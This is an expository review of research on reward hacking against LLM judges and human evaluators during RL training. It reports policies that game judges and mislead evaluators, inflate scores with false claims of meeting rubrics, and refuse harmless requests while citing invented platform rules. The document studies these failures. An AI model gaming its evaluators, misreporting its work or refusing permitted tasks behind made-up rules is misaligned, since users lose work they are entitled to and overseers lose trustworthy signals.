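In a well-known early experiment with human evaluators, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on two tasks (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2025, first released in 2024). In the first task, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Two scoring-only reward models graded the answers in separate runs, one trained for this task and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot responses. In the second task, the model wrote programs, and its reward depended on passing the two easiest tests of each problem.

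The researchers then gave people typically three to ten minutes to decide whether each output was correct. Training had not made the outputs correct more often, but people accepted more of the wrong ones. Their false-positive rate rose by 24 percentage points on the story questions and by 18 on the programs.

An appendix to *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* covers the reverse case, where only correct outputs earned a reward. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the story questions, the explanations no longer affected the reward. They were generally unconvincing, and people often marked the answers "unsure".

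*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the experiment's code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the result. In the story task, the reward model saw the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text. The policy saw only a short opening passage of each story because the code cut off the rest. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether these passages still contained enough information to answer the question, and it classified 88.6 per cent of the training examples and 86.4 per cent of the validation examples as having too little. Since the policy usually lacked the information to find the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, the policy could learn little except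 how to argue.

The critics first reproduced the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls slightly. They then gave both models the full story, replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama-3.1-8B, rewrote the prompts and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from about 49 to 72 per cent. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but the original pattern didn't return, so the missing text can't be the only cause. The new model or prompts must also have mattered. The critics reran only one of the two story settings and didn't repeat the human study. The programming task had milder problems. The code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code that people find hard to check.

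The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story on purpose, to imitate a person without time to check a long source. They also argued that many training pipelines shorten their inputs, and that the effect on the human evaluators was unintended, since nothing in the training aimed to deceive them.

The first part of the reply is reasonable, since people often approve work they can't check. But it doesn't explain why the policy should also lack the story. The experiment shows what a policy learns when it usually can't find the right answer and its evaluator can't recognise one. We can't infer much from it about how strong the effect would be if both had access to the evidence.

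### How far acceptance can drift from accuracy

In Zhou's experiment, the same model, Qwen3-4B, was both the policy and the judge. As the judge, it saw each school mathematics problem in full, and it could solve 93 per cent of them when working alone. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems from GSM8K and graded them without a reference answer. Training with direct preference optimization (DPO) then made the accepted answers more probable relative to the rejected ones. Afterwards, Zhou compared the trained policy's answers to 1,319 new problems with an answer key that the model had never seen.

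The policy had its usual thinking switched off, and the required output listed the final answer before the working. If the policy followed that order, the working could only justify a number the policy had already written. The judge's output also listed the score before the explanation, so it was in effect a scoring-only judge.

The difference between what such a judge reports and the truth follows from the rates defined earlier. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $T$ the judge's true-positive rate and $F$ its false-positive rate. The judge's overall pass rate is then

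$$p = aT + (1-a)F$$

Subtracting the accuracy gives the gap between judge and truth:

$$p - a = (1-a)F - a(1-T)$$

The first term counts wrong answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts correct answers that it rejects. Before training, the accuracy was 0.209, the true-positive rate 0.964 and the false-positive rate 0.651. The pass rate should then be

$$0.209 \times 0.964 + 0.791 \times 0.651 \approx 0.716$$

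which is the figure that Zhou reports. After training, the pass rate averaged 0.938 over three runs, while accuracy was 0.202. The judge passed 94 per cent of the answers when 20 per cent were right.

The 74-point gap is the study's headline result, but 51 of those points existed before any training. The untrained judge already accepted two-thirds of the wrong answers. Self-play added the other 23 points, almost entirely by raising the false-positive rate, since the number of correct answers barely changed and the judge already accepted nearly all of them.

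To test whether the judge's reward was responsible, Zhou repeated the training with the same data and algorithm but rewarded answers that matched the answer key. The gap then moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. In the matching run with the judge's reward, the pass rate rose by 14 points while accuracy stayed flat, so DPO itself doesn't produce convincing errors.

The errors also convinced judges that had played no part in the training. The table shows how often five judges accepted the policy's answers before and after self-play, in the run with the smallest effect. (The rates for correct answers are the sums of the published false-positive rates and discrimination.)

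| Judge | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers accepted | Discrimination (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 65.1% → 90.6% | 96.4% → 96.5% | 31.3 → 5.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% → 83.3% | 94.5% → 93.5% | 36.0 → 10.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% → 76.6% | 94.6% → 93.1% | 37.7 → 16.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% → 91.8% | 97.1% → 96.9% | 20.7 → 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% → 56.8% | 75.0% → 65.0% | 27.0 → 8.2 |

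The policy evidently exploited more than a quirk of its own judge, but the transfer to Llama is weaker than the fall in Llama's discrimination suggests. Llama accepted wrong answers only 9 percentage points more often, and more than half of its drop in discrimination came from rejecting more correct answers. Requiring several judges to agree helped only a little.

### When the gap is small

The false-positive rate can't exceed 1, so the gap can't exceed $1-a$. This bound holds for any judge, so it isn't falsifiable, although Zhou calls it that. The experiments can only test how close training gets to it.

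| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B policy, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 |
| 8B policy, mathematics, reasoning suppressed | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 |
| 4B policy, mathematics, reasoning allowed | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 |
| 4B policy, factual questions | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 |

With reasoning switched on, the 4B policy solved most problems and the gap almost disappeared. This is an important limit on the main result, because people normally let a model reason about arithmetic. Zhou suppressed the reasoning to imitate a policy working on problems at the edge of its ability.

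The gap can be small even when the judge accepts a large share of the wrong answers. In the third row, it still accepted 54 per cent of them after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers. The gap could widen again if the same pair were given harder problems.

Zhou also found a large gap in programming without suppressing anything. Qwen3-1.7B reasoned at length and wrote programs that passed the hidden tests about 30 per cent of the time. As its own judge, it accepted 45 per cent of the wrong programs, even though it apparently wrote an assessment before each verdict. Zhou did not then train the model, but imitated training by generating 16 programs for each problem and keeping the one the judge rated highest. Compared with picking a program at random, this selection alone raised the gap from 20 to 59 points, while the share of chosen programs that worked rose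 only from 27 to 29 per cent.

Training doesn't always teach a policy to exploit the judge's weakness. When Zhou repeated the self-play on school mathematics with Gemma-3-12B, again with low accuracy, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs but not in the other two. In those three runs, the false-positive rate rose from 54 per cent to between 75 and 82 per cent. The outputs also became longer, and 40 to 44 per cent of them hit the length limit, compared with 14 per cent before. Gemma may therefore have learned partly to write at length, whereas the Qwen policy's accepted errors became shorter.

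### Twelve pairs of policy and judge

In Zhou's main experiment the policy graded itself, whereas Wang used separate judges whose parameters stayed fixed. Wang tested two policies, Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters that had been briefly fine-tuned on worked solutions. The eight judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters, and they gave only a score, without seeing a reference answer. Wang trained 12 policy-judge combinations with GRPO, most of them in four separate runs.

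The first two results columns below come from 200 problems outside the training set, measured at the start of training and after 150 steps. The last column comes from the training responses and compares the start with steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Policy | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 43% → 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 45% → 99% |
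| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 27% → 86% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 27% → 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.5B | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 28% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 16% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% | 22% → 54% |

None of the 12 combinations gained more than 4 points of accuracy on average at any stage of training. With weak judges, accuracy fell sharply. The OLMo-2 1B judge ended up accepting every answer from a policy that was right 2 per cent of the time. This 98-point gap between acceptance and accuracy is far above the 67-point ceiling implied by the policy's starting accuracy. Zhou estimates the ceiling from starting accuracy on the grounds that self-play leaves accuracy unchanged, so the estimate is too low when accuracy falls during training.

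Wang also ran a control in which the reward came from the answer key. On 500 problems, the 1.5B policy's accuracy rose by 5.4 points, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to 9.6. This policy could therefore improve with training, but it had not done so under the judges' rewards. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, so the judges may not be the reason it failed to improve under their rewards. Its large losses under weak judges do seem to be due to those judges, because it ended the control run at about its starting accuracy.

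Accuracy on the training responses was misleading. It rose early in 11 of the 12 combinations, mostly because the policy learned to give its most probable answer more often. The policy samples its training responses partly at random, and its most probable answers were better than these samples from the start. After 50 steps against the 3B Qwen judge, for example, the 1.5B policy's random samples were 23 points more accurate, while its most probable answers had gained 3.5 points, which could be chance.

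### Is it the judge's skill or the gap?

One view of judge exploitation is that its speed depends on the capability gap, meaning how much stronger the judge is than the policy. The alternative is that it depends on the judge alone. Wang measured a judge's skill by its AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. The gap is then

$$\text{gap} = \text{logit}(\text{AUC}) - \text{logit}(\text{policy accuracy}), \qquad \text{logit}(x) = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$$

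The 3B Qwen judge has an AUC of 0.844 and is paired with a 0.5B policy whose accuracy is 0.33, which gives a gap of 2.40. The 7B judge has an AUC of 0.873 and is paired with a 1.5B policy whose accuracy is 0.61, which gives a gap of 1.49. The 0.5B policy took about 26 steps to raise the 3B judge's false-positive rate halfway from its starting value to 100 per cent, while the 1.5B policy took about 90 steps to do the same to the 7B judge. If the gap determined the speed, the 0.5B policy should have taken at least as long as the 1.5B policy. Wang chose this comparison and a second one in advance, and both results pointed the same way.

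Across all 12 combinations, judges with a higher AUC tended to accept fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.69. The corresponding correlation for the gap was −0.30, and its uncertainty range included zero. But Wang couldn't formally separate the two explanations. The accuracy term in the formula is constant for any one policy, so ranking the judges by gap or by AUC gives the same order. Only a comparison between policies can distinguish the explanations, and Wang had only two policies to compare.

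The experiment also barely tests the case that worries people most, in which the judge is weaker than the policy. Only one judge, Qwen3-0.6B, had fewer parameters than its policy, and it solved the problems about as well as the policy did.

Across model families, a judge's size was a poor guide to how many wrong answers it accepted. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters trained against the 0.5B policy, the Qwen judge ended up accepting 47 per cent of the wrong answers, the Llama judge 76 per cent and the OLMo judge 89 per cent. The Qwen judge did best even though it might have been expected to share the Qwen policy's blind spots. It had the highest AUC of the three, which seems to have mattered more.

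### Convincing without rhetoric

The wrong answers that passed Wang's judges were mostly wrong plans carried out fluently, and they contained little of what people usually mean by persuasion. There was no sign that longer answers did better. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter than those it rejected (for example, 124 against 146 tokens with a 3B Qwen judge), and in the other they were about the same length.

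The policies also don't seem to have exploited weak judges' poor arithmetic. Calculation errors made up 10 of 40 accepted answers with the 1.5B Qwen judge, 12 of 40 with the 3B judge and 9 of 40 with the 7B judge. When Wang showed the accepted errors to a Llama judge with 3 billion parameters, those from training against the 3B and 7B Qwen judges had some extra success, but those from training against the 1.5B judge had little or none. Fooling a better judge may require errors that are more convincing in general, although a few of the answers from the 7B runs were correct and the program that compared them with the key had misread them.

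Why did the policies not simply add that they had checked the answer twice? Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, offer an account that fits. A policy can learn a trick only if it sometimes produces it and the judge sometimes rewards it. They call the expected number of rewarded uses per training step the trick's *exposure*:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

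where $N$ is the number of responses per step and the propensity is the share of responses that use the trick.

We can apply the formula roughly to Wang's 1.5B policy and 7B judge. Each step had 64 responses, about half of them wrong at first, and the judge accepted about 22 per cent of the wrong ones, which makes about 7 rewarded wrong answers per step. A boast that the policy never writes has an exposure of zero, however highly the judge might score it. A small model that has just learned to imitate plain textbook solutions probably writes very few boasts.

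Lyu and colleagues tested the idea on 14 tricks. Thirteen were the kinds of misleading text that Huang and colleagues had used, such as a single opening brace. The seven judges had the reference answer. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, used the tricks on its own only 19 times in 174,760 responses, so the researchers planted them in its fine-tuning data at different rates and recorded each trick's exposure before training began.

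In 12 of the 36 main runs, a trick spread through the policy's answers. The first trick to spread had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but it had the highest false-positive rate in only 6 and the highest propensity in only 2. A list of a judge's flaws is therefore not enough to predict which one a policy will exploit.

This also helps explain why training went wrong with Huang and colleagues' fine-tuned verifier but not with the model it came from. Lyu and colleagues found that the fine-tuned verifier accepted the opening brace on 63 per cent of problems and the original on 13 per cent. When they trained the same policies against each verifier on hard problems, the policies exploited the fine-tuned verifier in all three runs and the original in one, where a trick's exposure was high enough.

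One of their tests comes closer to persuasion. The researchers planted two kinds of unsupported claim, one citing the writer's advanced algorithms and the other citing unnamed theorems that supposedly proved the answer. The judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, accepted the theorem claim on 90 per cent of problems and the algorithm claim on 61 per cent. But the policy wrote the algorithm claim several times as often, and that claim spread first in both runs. The theorem claim later replaced it in one run, but in the other the policy had stopped writing the theorem claim before it could catch up.

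GRPO's use of group averages explains the order in which rhetorical tricks spread. At first, few responses in a group earn a reward, and the trick that earns the most rewards in total spreads fastest. Once one trick fills most of the group, the average reward is close to that trick's acceptance rate, so only responses that the judge accepts more often can still become more common. Frequency therefore decides which rhetoric spreads first, and its power to convince the judge matters more later, provided the policy still produces alternatives.

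These runs don't show how often rhetoric would appear if it weren't planted, and they cover only one small policy. A more fluent model would presumably use more rhetoric from the start, and policies trained against a Gemini judge did start using it.

Tricks spread only on hard problems, which the untrained policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, a trick spread on the hard problems and not on the easy ones, and the opposite never happened. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of a group of eight responses, GRPO gives each accepted response an advantage of

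$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

With the vulnerable judges, $q$ was about 0.2 on hard problems and 0.65 on easy ones, which gives advantages of about 1.9 and 0.7. An accepted trick gets a larger advantage when most of the honest attempts alongside it fail. The two sets of problems also had different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause. Together with Zhou's formula, this gives two reasons to expect trouble at the edge of a policy's ability: there are more wrong answers to make acceptable, and each one that is accepted changes the policy more.

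### What carries over to new questions

Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, tested how a judge's errors affect a policy's answers to new questions, since the policy might only memorise the wrong answers that earned it a reward. Their policies, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered factual questions in a few words or wrote "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. Most judges were models of similar size that gave a probability that the answer was correct, without reasoning or a reference answer. The answers contained no justification, so the experiment tests the effects of the judges' errors rather than persuasion as such.

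Judges accepted wrong answers from the policy they had trained more often than other judges did, but mostly on the training questions. The difference was 34 percentage points on those questions and 3 points on new ones.

This seems to conflict with the mathematics experiments, where judges accepted many more answers to problems outside the training set. This may be because a policy can reuse a way of setting out a solution on thousands of problems, but can't reuse a wrong capital city on any other question. Yue and Vance found that the form of an answer did carry over. In all eight runs, training with a grader that rewarded long answers led to long answers on new questions. This isn't always harmful. When an OLMo judge led Llama to answer in full sentences on one dataset, a third of the answers it used to get wrong became correct. But if justifications behave like other features of form,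 a policy that learns a persuasive style on some questions will probably use it on all of them.

The policies also learned to avoid whole categories of question in which the judges rejected correct answers. At ordinary settings the judges accepted too many wrong answers, and the policies never learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. At the strictest setting, the judges accepted only 35 per cent of the untrained policy's answers, and a Qwen judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. Llama then refused to answer 98 per cent of the questions about such capitals that it had previously got right, none of which had appeared in training. It no longer named the capital of the Roman Empire or Yugoslavia, but it still named Kazakhstan's. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", Llama answered 94 per cent of the refused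 questions correctly.

Those twelve verdicts were enough to cause the damage. In another set of runs, with a grader as lenient overall as the answer key, the researchers changed only the verdicts on the twelve answers. Llama refused 5 per cent of the questions about capitals of former states when the grader accepted all twelve answers, and 90 per cent when it rejected them all. Raising the threshold is an obvious response to a judge that accepts too much, but it can make a policy stop giving a whole category of correct answers. The loss wasn't visible in overall accuracy or the rate of abstention.

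Knowledge of the right answers carried over much less. Even when graders had the right answers, training corrected only about one more answer in a hundred on new questions than training without that information. Rewarding correct answers in mathematics also produced gains that were modest next to the changes in what judges accepted: 3 points in Zhou's control and 5 in Wang's larger policy. In runs this short, policies apparently learn a judge's preferences faster than they learn to answer correctly.

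Yue and Vance then tried grading answers by agreement. They sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy, and if at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Averaged over six combinations of policy and dataset, this worked almost as well as using the real answer key. Arguments can't affect the grade because the grader doesn't process them, but the key includes whatever errors the untrained policy makes consistently. The method did worst with Qwen on a trivia dataset, where answers were right only half the time even when 29 of the 32 samples agreed.

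## Does a reasoning judge stop a policy from arguing for bad answers?

Reasoning judges did not stop policies from arguing for bad answers in the experiment that tested this most directly. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning judges, which do better on fixed test sets, also train better policies. Policies trained against these judges learned to refuse harmless requests and defend the refusals with invented rules, and a much stronger judge gave these responses high marks.

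### How the experiment worked

The prompts were general requests, such as for essays and advice, which have no answer key, so the researchers used a gold-standard judge as a substitute. The judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It read a request and a response, reasoned at length without a reference answer, and scored the response from 0 to 9.

About 164,000 of these judgments became training data for smaller judges, built from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output the mark directly. The reasoning judges, which went up to only 8 billion parameters because of their cost, first learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's written reasoning along with its marks, a step known as distillation. They then went through reinforcement learning with the reward

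$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $s$ is the gold-standard mark and $\hat{s}$ the smaller judge's mark. A judge that is one mark out loses about 0.01, and one that is nine marks out gets nothing. (An unreadable mark earned −1, and most of the improvement at this stage came from better formatting.)

After this training, the reasoning and non-reasoning judges agreed with the gold-standard judge about equally well on fixed responses. Liu and colleagues measured agreement on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is what chance would give. The 14B non-reasoning judge scored 88, the 4B reasoning judge 86 and the 8B reasoning judge 89.

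The judges then supplied the reward for training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Instruct as policies with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. During training, gpt-oss-120b graded the policies' responses to 1,000 held-out prompts.

### Two kinds of judge, two kinds of failure

Every policy trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their scores from gpt-oss-120b fell. With larger judges, the gpt-oss-120b scores peaked higher and fell later. Similarly, Wang found that policies fooled the larger judges in a family to a lesser degree. But even the 14B judge didn't prevent reward hacking, and neither did a penalty for drifting from the starting model, tried at four strengths.

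With the 4B and 8B reasoning judges, the gold-standard marks kept rising too. They rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggests that the policies had found a new strategy. (The 1.7B reasoning judge fell in between. Its policies reached a higher peak than those of its non-reasoning counterpart and declined less, but they still declined.)

The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs of the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge and found the same strategy in all of them. The policy refused the request and claimed that a platform rule forbade it. It then signalled that the response had ended, but went on to praise the refusal and make up a rule tailored to the request. For example, when a user asked for at least 350 words on habits to change in order to become successful, the policy refused, citing a ban on writing essays about personal development.

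In its reasoning about this response, gpt-oss-120b stated the invented rule as a fact, although the only source for it was the response itself. It concluded that the refusal was correct, noted that the response contained no adversarial content, and gave the response a score of 9. The judge's prompt already included markers showing where the response began and ended. It also included a warning about responses crafted to get a high score, because earlier trial runs had produced some. The researchers rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, without success.

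This is partly persuasion in the sense used so far. The invented rule is a false premise that would justify refusing if it were true, and the praise is rhetoric. The false ending instead interferes with how the judge separates the response from the judge's own instructions. The experiment doesn't show how much each part contributed, but this could be tested by deleting one part at a time and having gpt-oss-120b grade the response again. The judge's written reasoning suggests, but can't prove, that the rule mattered most, since the judge's whole case for the refusal depended on that rule.

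### A score of 89.6 per cent for refusing to write

The same Llama policy scored 89.6 per cent on the 250 creative-writing requests in Arena-Hard V2, slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (89.2) and well above Gemini 2.5 (85.2), but below o3 (92.4). If the score reflected the quality of the writing, it would be an extraordinary result for a policy with 8 billion parameters.

The score measures how often GPT-4.1, the benchmark's judge in this test, prefers the policy's response to one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, after an adjustment for style. Liu and colleagues attribute the score to the strategy of refusal and self-praise. If they are right, the policy beat a competent model nine times out of ten while mostly refusing to do the task. GPT-4.1 played no part in the training, compared two responses instead of marking one, and saw different kinds of request, so the strategy exploits something more general than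 a quirk of gpt-oss-120b.

However, it didn't work equally well everywhere. On the benchmark's 500 hard prompts, which include software and mathematics problems, the policy scored 39.1 per cent. The policies that started from the two Qwen models also did worse on Arena-Hard than the Llama policy.

The researchers got an even higher score with judges that choose between two responses. They trained two 8B judges, one that reasons and one that doesn't. The reasoning judge matched the gold-standard choice on 94.8 per cent of pairs, and the other on 90.0 per cent. Again, training with the non-reasoning judge led to reward hacking, while the policy trained with the reasoning judge scored well with gpt-oss-120b. On Arena-Hard, that policy scored 90.8 per cent for creative writing and 86.2 per cent for hard prompts, about level with o3. Without the adjustment for style, it scored 99.2 and 97.2 per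 cent.

This policy had instead learned to argue by restating the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met and the competing response probably didn't. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as the user's own and marked the competing response down for missing them. On the hard prompts, the benchmark instructs GPT-4.1 to write its own answer before judging, but that offers little protection if the response can change how GPT-4.1 interprets the request.

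### What made the reasoning judges different

Liu and colleagues varied the judges' design to find out why only some judges produced policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. The judges in the table each scored one response at a time.

| Judge | Reasons first? | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' marks from gpt-oss-120b late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B | No | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, given rubrics | No | 89.7 | Fell |
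| 4B, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 85.1 | Fell |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Yes | 86.0 | Fell |
| 4B, distilled | Yes | 85.9 | High |
| 8B, distilled, 982 tokens of reasoning | Yes | 89.3 | High |
| 8B, distilled, 200 tokens | Yes | 86.0 | Lower on average than with 982 tokens |
| 8B, distilled, 43 tokens | Yes | 79.9 | Fell |

Reasoning wasn't enough by itself to prevent reward hacking, as a comparison of the two 4B judges shows most clearly. Both reasoned, and their agreement with the gold-standard judge differed by less than a point. But one had learned to reason by imitating gpt-oss-120b, while the other had only been rewarded for accurate marks. Policies trained with the second judge showed the same reward hacking as those trained with non-reasoning judges.

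In the rubric test, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria for each request, and the non-reasoning judge received the list. With it, the judge had the highest agreement in the table, but the policies trained against that judge still failed. Choosing the judge with the highest agreement on fixed responses would therefore have meant choosing one that led to reward hacking.

Longer reasoning made judges harder to hack, at least according to the gold-standard judge's scores. A judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning gave policies high rewards sooner than one that averaged 200, and the hacking was more severe. But the judges that reasoned less also agreed less with gpt-oss-120b, and the one with the shortest reasoning was trained on about 125,000 examples instead of roughly 165,000, so reasoning length wasn't the only difference between them.

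When the researchers used Qwen3-4B as a reasoning judge without fine-tuning, the rewards it gave rose quickly, but the policies improved only a little as judged by gpt-oss-120b.

### Copying a judge's weaknesses

Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning is essential, and that supervising the process may be better than supervising only the outcome. This is reasonable if the aim is to score well with the gold-standard judge, but the results look different if the aim is good responses. Policies learned to get nearly the highest possible reward from almost every trained judge, and the results varied in whether the trick that worked on a small trained judge also worked on the large gold-standard judge.

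Distillation could explain why the policy also fooled gpt-oss-120b. A small judge trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning learns its standards, but presumably also its tendency to accept a rule because a response cites it. A policy that learns to exploit this weakness in the small judge can therefore exploit it in gpt-oss-120b too. A judge trained only on scores has different weaknesses, and gpt-oss-120b can detect the tricks that exploit them.

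Another explanation is that the distilled judges were harder to fool. They might have caught the easy tricks, leaving only a strategy that could fool almost any language model. The long delay before the jump fits this explanation, and so does the success with GPT-4.1, since none of the judges had learned from GPT-4.1's reasoning. In mathematics, convincing errors also fooled judges that weren't used in training. One could test the explanations by distilling judges from two unrelated models, training a policy against each, and checking whether each policy mainly fools the model its judge was distilled from.

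Either way, agreement between judges failed as a safeguard. The small judge, the gold-standard judge (gpt-oss-120b) and GPT-4.1 all approved the outputs, and the problem was found only when people read them. This also weakens the case for reasoning judges over non-reasoning ones, because gpt-oss-120b did catch the failure when a policy fooled a non-reasoning judge.

xVerify, which also wrote no reasoning, held up in training, but it had the correct answer and the judges here did not.

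### A different gold-standard judge, the opposite result

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, asked nearly the same question about creative writing and found that judges that didn't reason usually trained better policies. Their gold-standard judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that picked the better of two stories without writing any reasoning. It was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, in which the story with more votes counted as better, and it agreed with the votes on 79 per cent of held-out pairs.

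The researchers used the gold-standard judge's verdicts to train smaller judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. On fixed pairs of responses, the reasoning judges were more accurate than the non-reasoning judges at every size. The researchers then used the judges to train policies with online DPO, in which the judge compares pairs of responses from the current policy. They rated the policies with Elo scores based on the gold-standard judge's preferences. In seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the non-reasoning judge reached a higher peak score. Its average lead over all eight was 126 points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67 per cent of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the lead was clearly larger than chance would explain.

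The reasoning judges' policies also lost more after their peak, 130 points on average compared with 60. More accurate judges didn't always produce better policies. A 4B reasoning judge that was 79.2 per cent accurate partway through its own training produced a stronger policy than a later version that was 82.3 per cent accurate.

A difference in the gold-standard judges might explain the opposite results. In each study, the winning judges were of the same type as the gold-standard judge, which reasoned in Liu and colleagues' study but not in Raychev and colleagues'. Perhaps judges of the same type share preferences and weaknesses, so policies trained with one also score well with another. Raychev and colleagues raise a version of this possibility. They also had another model, Qwen3-235B, compare 80 pairs of stories from the best policies trained with each type of judge. It preferred the story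 from the non-reasoning judge's policy in 42 pairs, barely more than half.

The other difference is that their reasoning judges had no gold-standard reasoning to imitate. They learned from verdicts alone, like the judges that policies also hacked in the other experiment. On this reading, the studies don't conflict, and both suggest that a judge rewarded only for its verdicts is poorly suited to training policies, even when it reasons. However, Raychev and colleagues trained their two kinds of judge with different methods, so their results can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

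A high rating was again weak evidence of good writing. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the non-reasoning judge's best policy began with the same line.

### Do larger judges help?

Larger judges helped in both studies. With a 4-billion-parameter policy, Raychev and colleagues' non-reasoning judges produced a peak rating of 1,488 at 4 billion parameters, 1,549 at 8 billion and 1,719 at 14 billion, so judges larger than the policy did better than one of the same size. With reasoning judges, the gain stopped at 8 billion parameters, where the peak rating was 1,507, compared with 1,451 at 14 billion.

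With a 4B reasoning judge, larger policies peaked earlier in training. The two smallest policies were still near their best at the end of about 460 steps, while the 4B policy peaked around step 320 and the 8B policy around step 130. More capable policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but we can't tell from the ratings alone whether that happened here.

More training data for the judge brings slower gains. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold-standard reward model and smaller ones with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and found that performance grows roughly as

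$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and $K$ limits how far the policy may move from its starting point. Once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, further optimization brings no more improvement. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would then raise performance by only about 12 per cent. The formula describes performance as a gold-standard model measures it, so it can't warn of a trick that fools that model too.

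### Claiming to have met the criteria

A rubric breaks quality into criteria. A judge marks each one as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the response meets. This should make persuasion harder because the judge has to look for particular content, but a policy can still learn to claim that the content is there when it is missing.

In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied a policy trained on science questions with Qwen3-32B as the judge. The policy first learned from model answers written to satisfy the rubrics, then went through reinforcement learning. After 600 steps, 75.2 per cent of its responses contained phrases about their own correctness, length or compliance with the rubric. One task was a derivation in statistical physics. The policy's response included claims that the derivation was complete, that the text was at least 7,000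 words long and that it met the criteria. The judge gave this response full marks, but gave 0.648 to another policy's response, which worked through the equations.

The researchers then had the same judge mark the flagged responses again, with an instruction not to give credit for such claims alone. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, so the judge could detect the missing content but didn't check for it properly until instructed to. By contrast, gpt-oss-120b kept accepting the invented rules after similar warnings. A claim to have included an equation is easier to check than a claim about a platform's rules, because the judge needs only the response itself.

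The policy's earlier training also mattered. The researchers replaced training on model answers with a method in which a teacher model guides the policy's own attempts word by word. Only 1.7 per cent of responses then contained such phrases, and the stricter marking lowered the score only from 0.894 to 0.889. A policy that has imitated answers written for a rubric may already make some of these claims, and reinforcement learning can then make them more common.

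Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately rewarded self-praise. Qwen3.5-27B scored each response against a rubric, and a second copy added a bonus of 0.5 if the response praised itself. On instruction-following tasks, the policy, Qwen3-4B, began to exploit the bonus only at about step 478. When the bonus was for certain words instead, it began at step 116. The policy praised its own responses in 95 per cent of trials when asked to. But early in training, self-praise tended to appear in worse responses, so learning to do the task well probably discouraged it at first.

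Once the policy did exploit the bonus, it became much worse at following instructions. It scored 23.7 per cent on an instruction-following benchmark, compared with 33.3 after training without the bonus and 31.7 before any training. But its Arena-Hard score was 10.5, slightly higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without the bonus, so a benchmark that relies on a language model's preferences again failed to show the damage.

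### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

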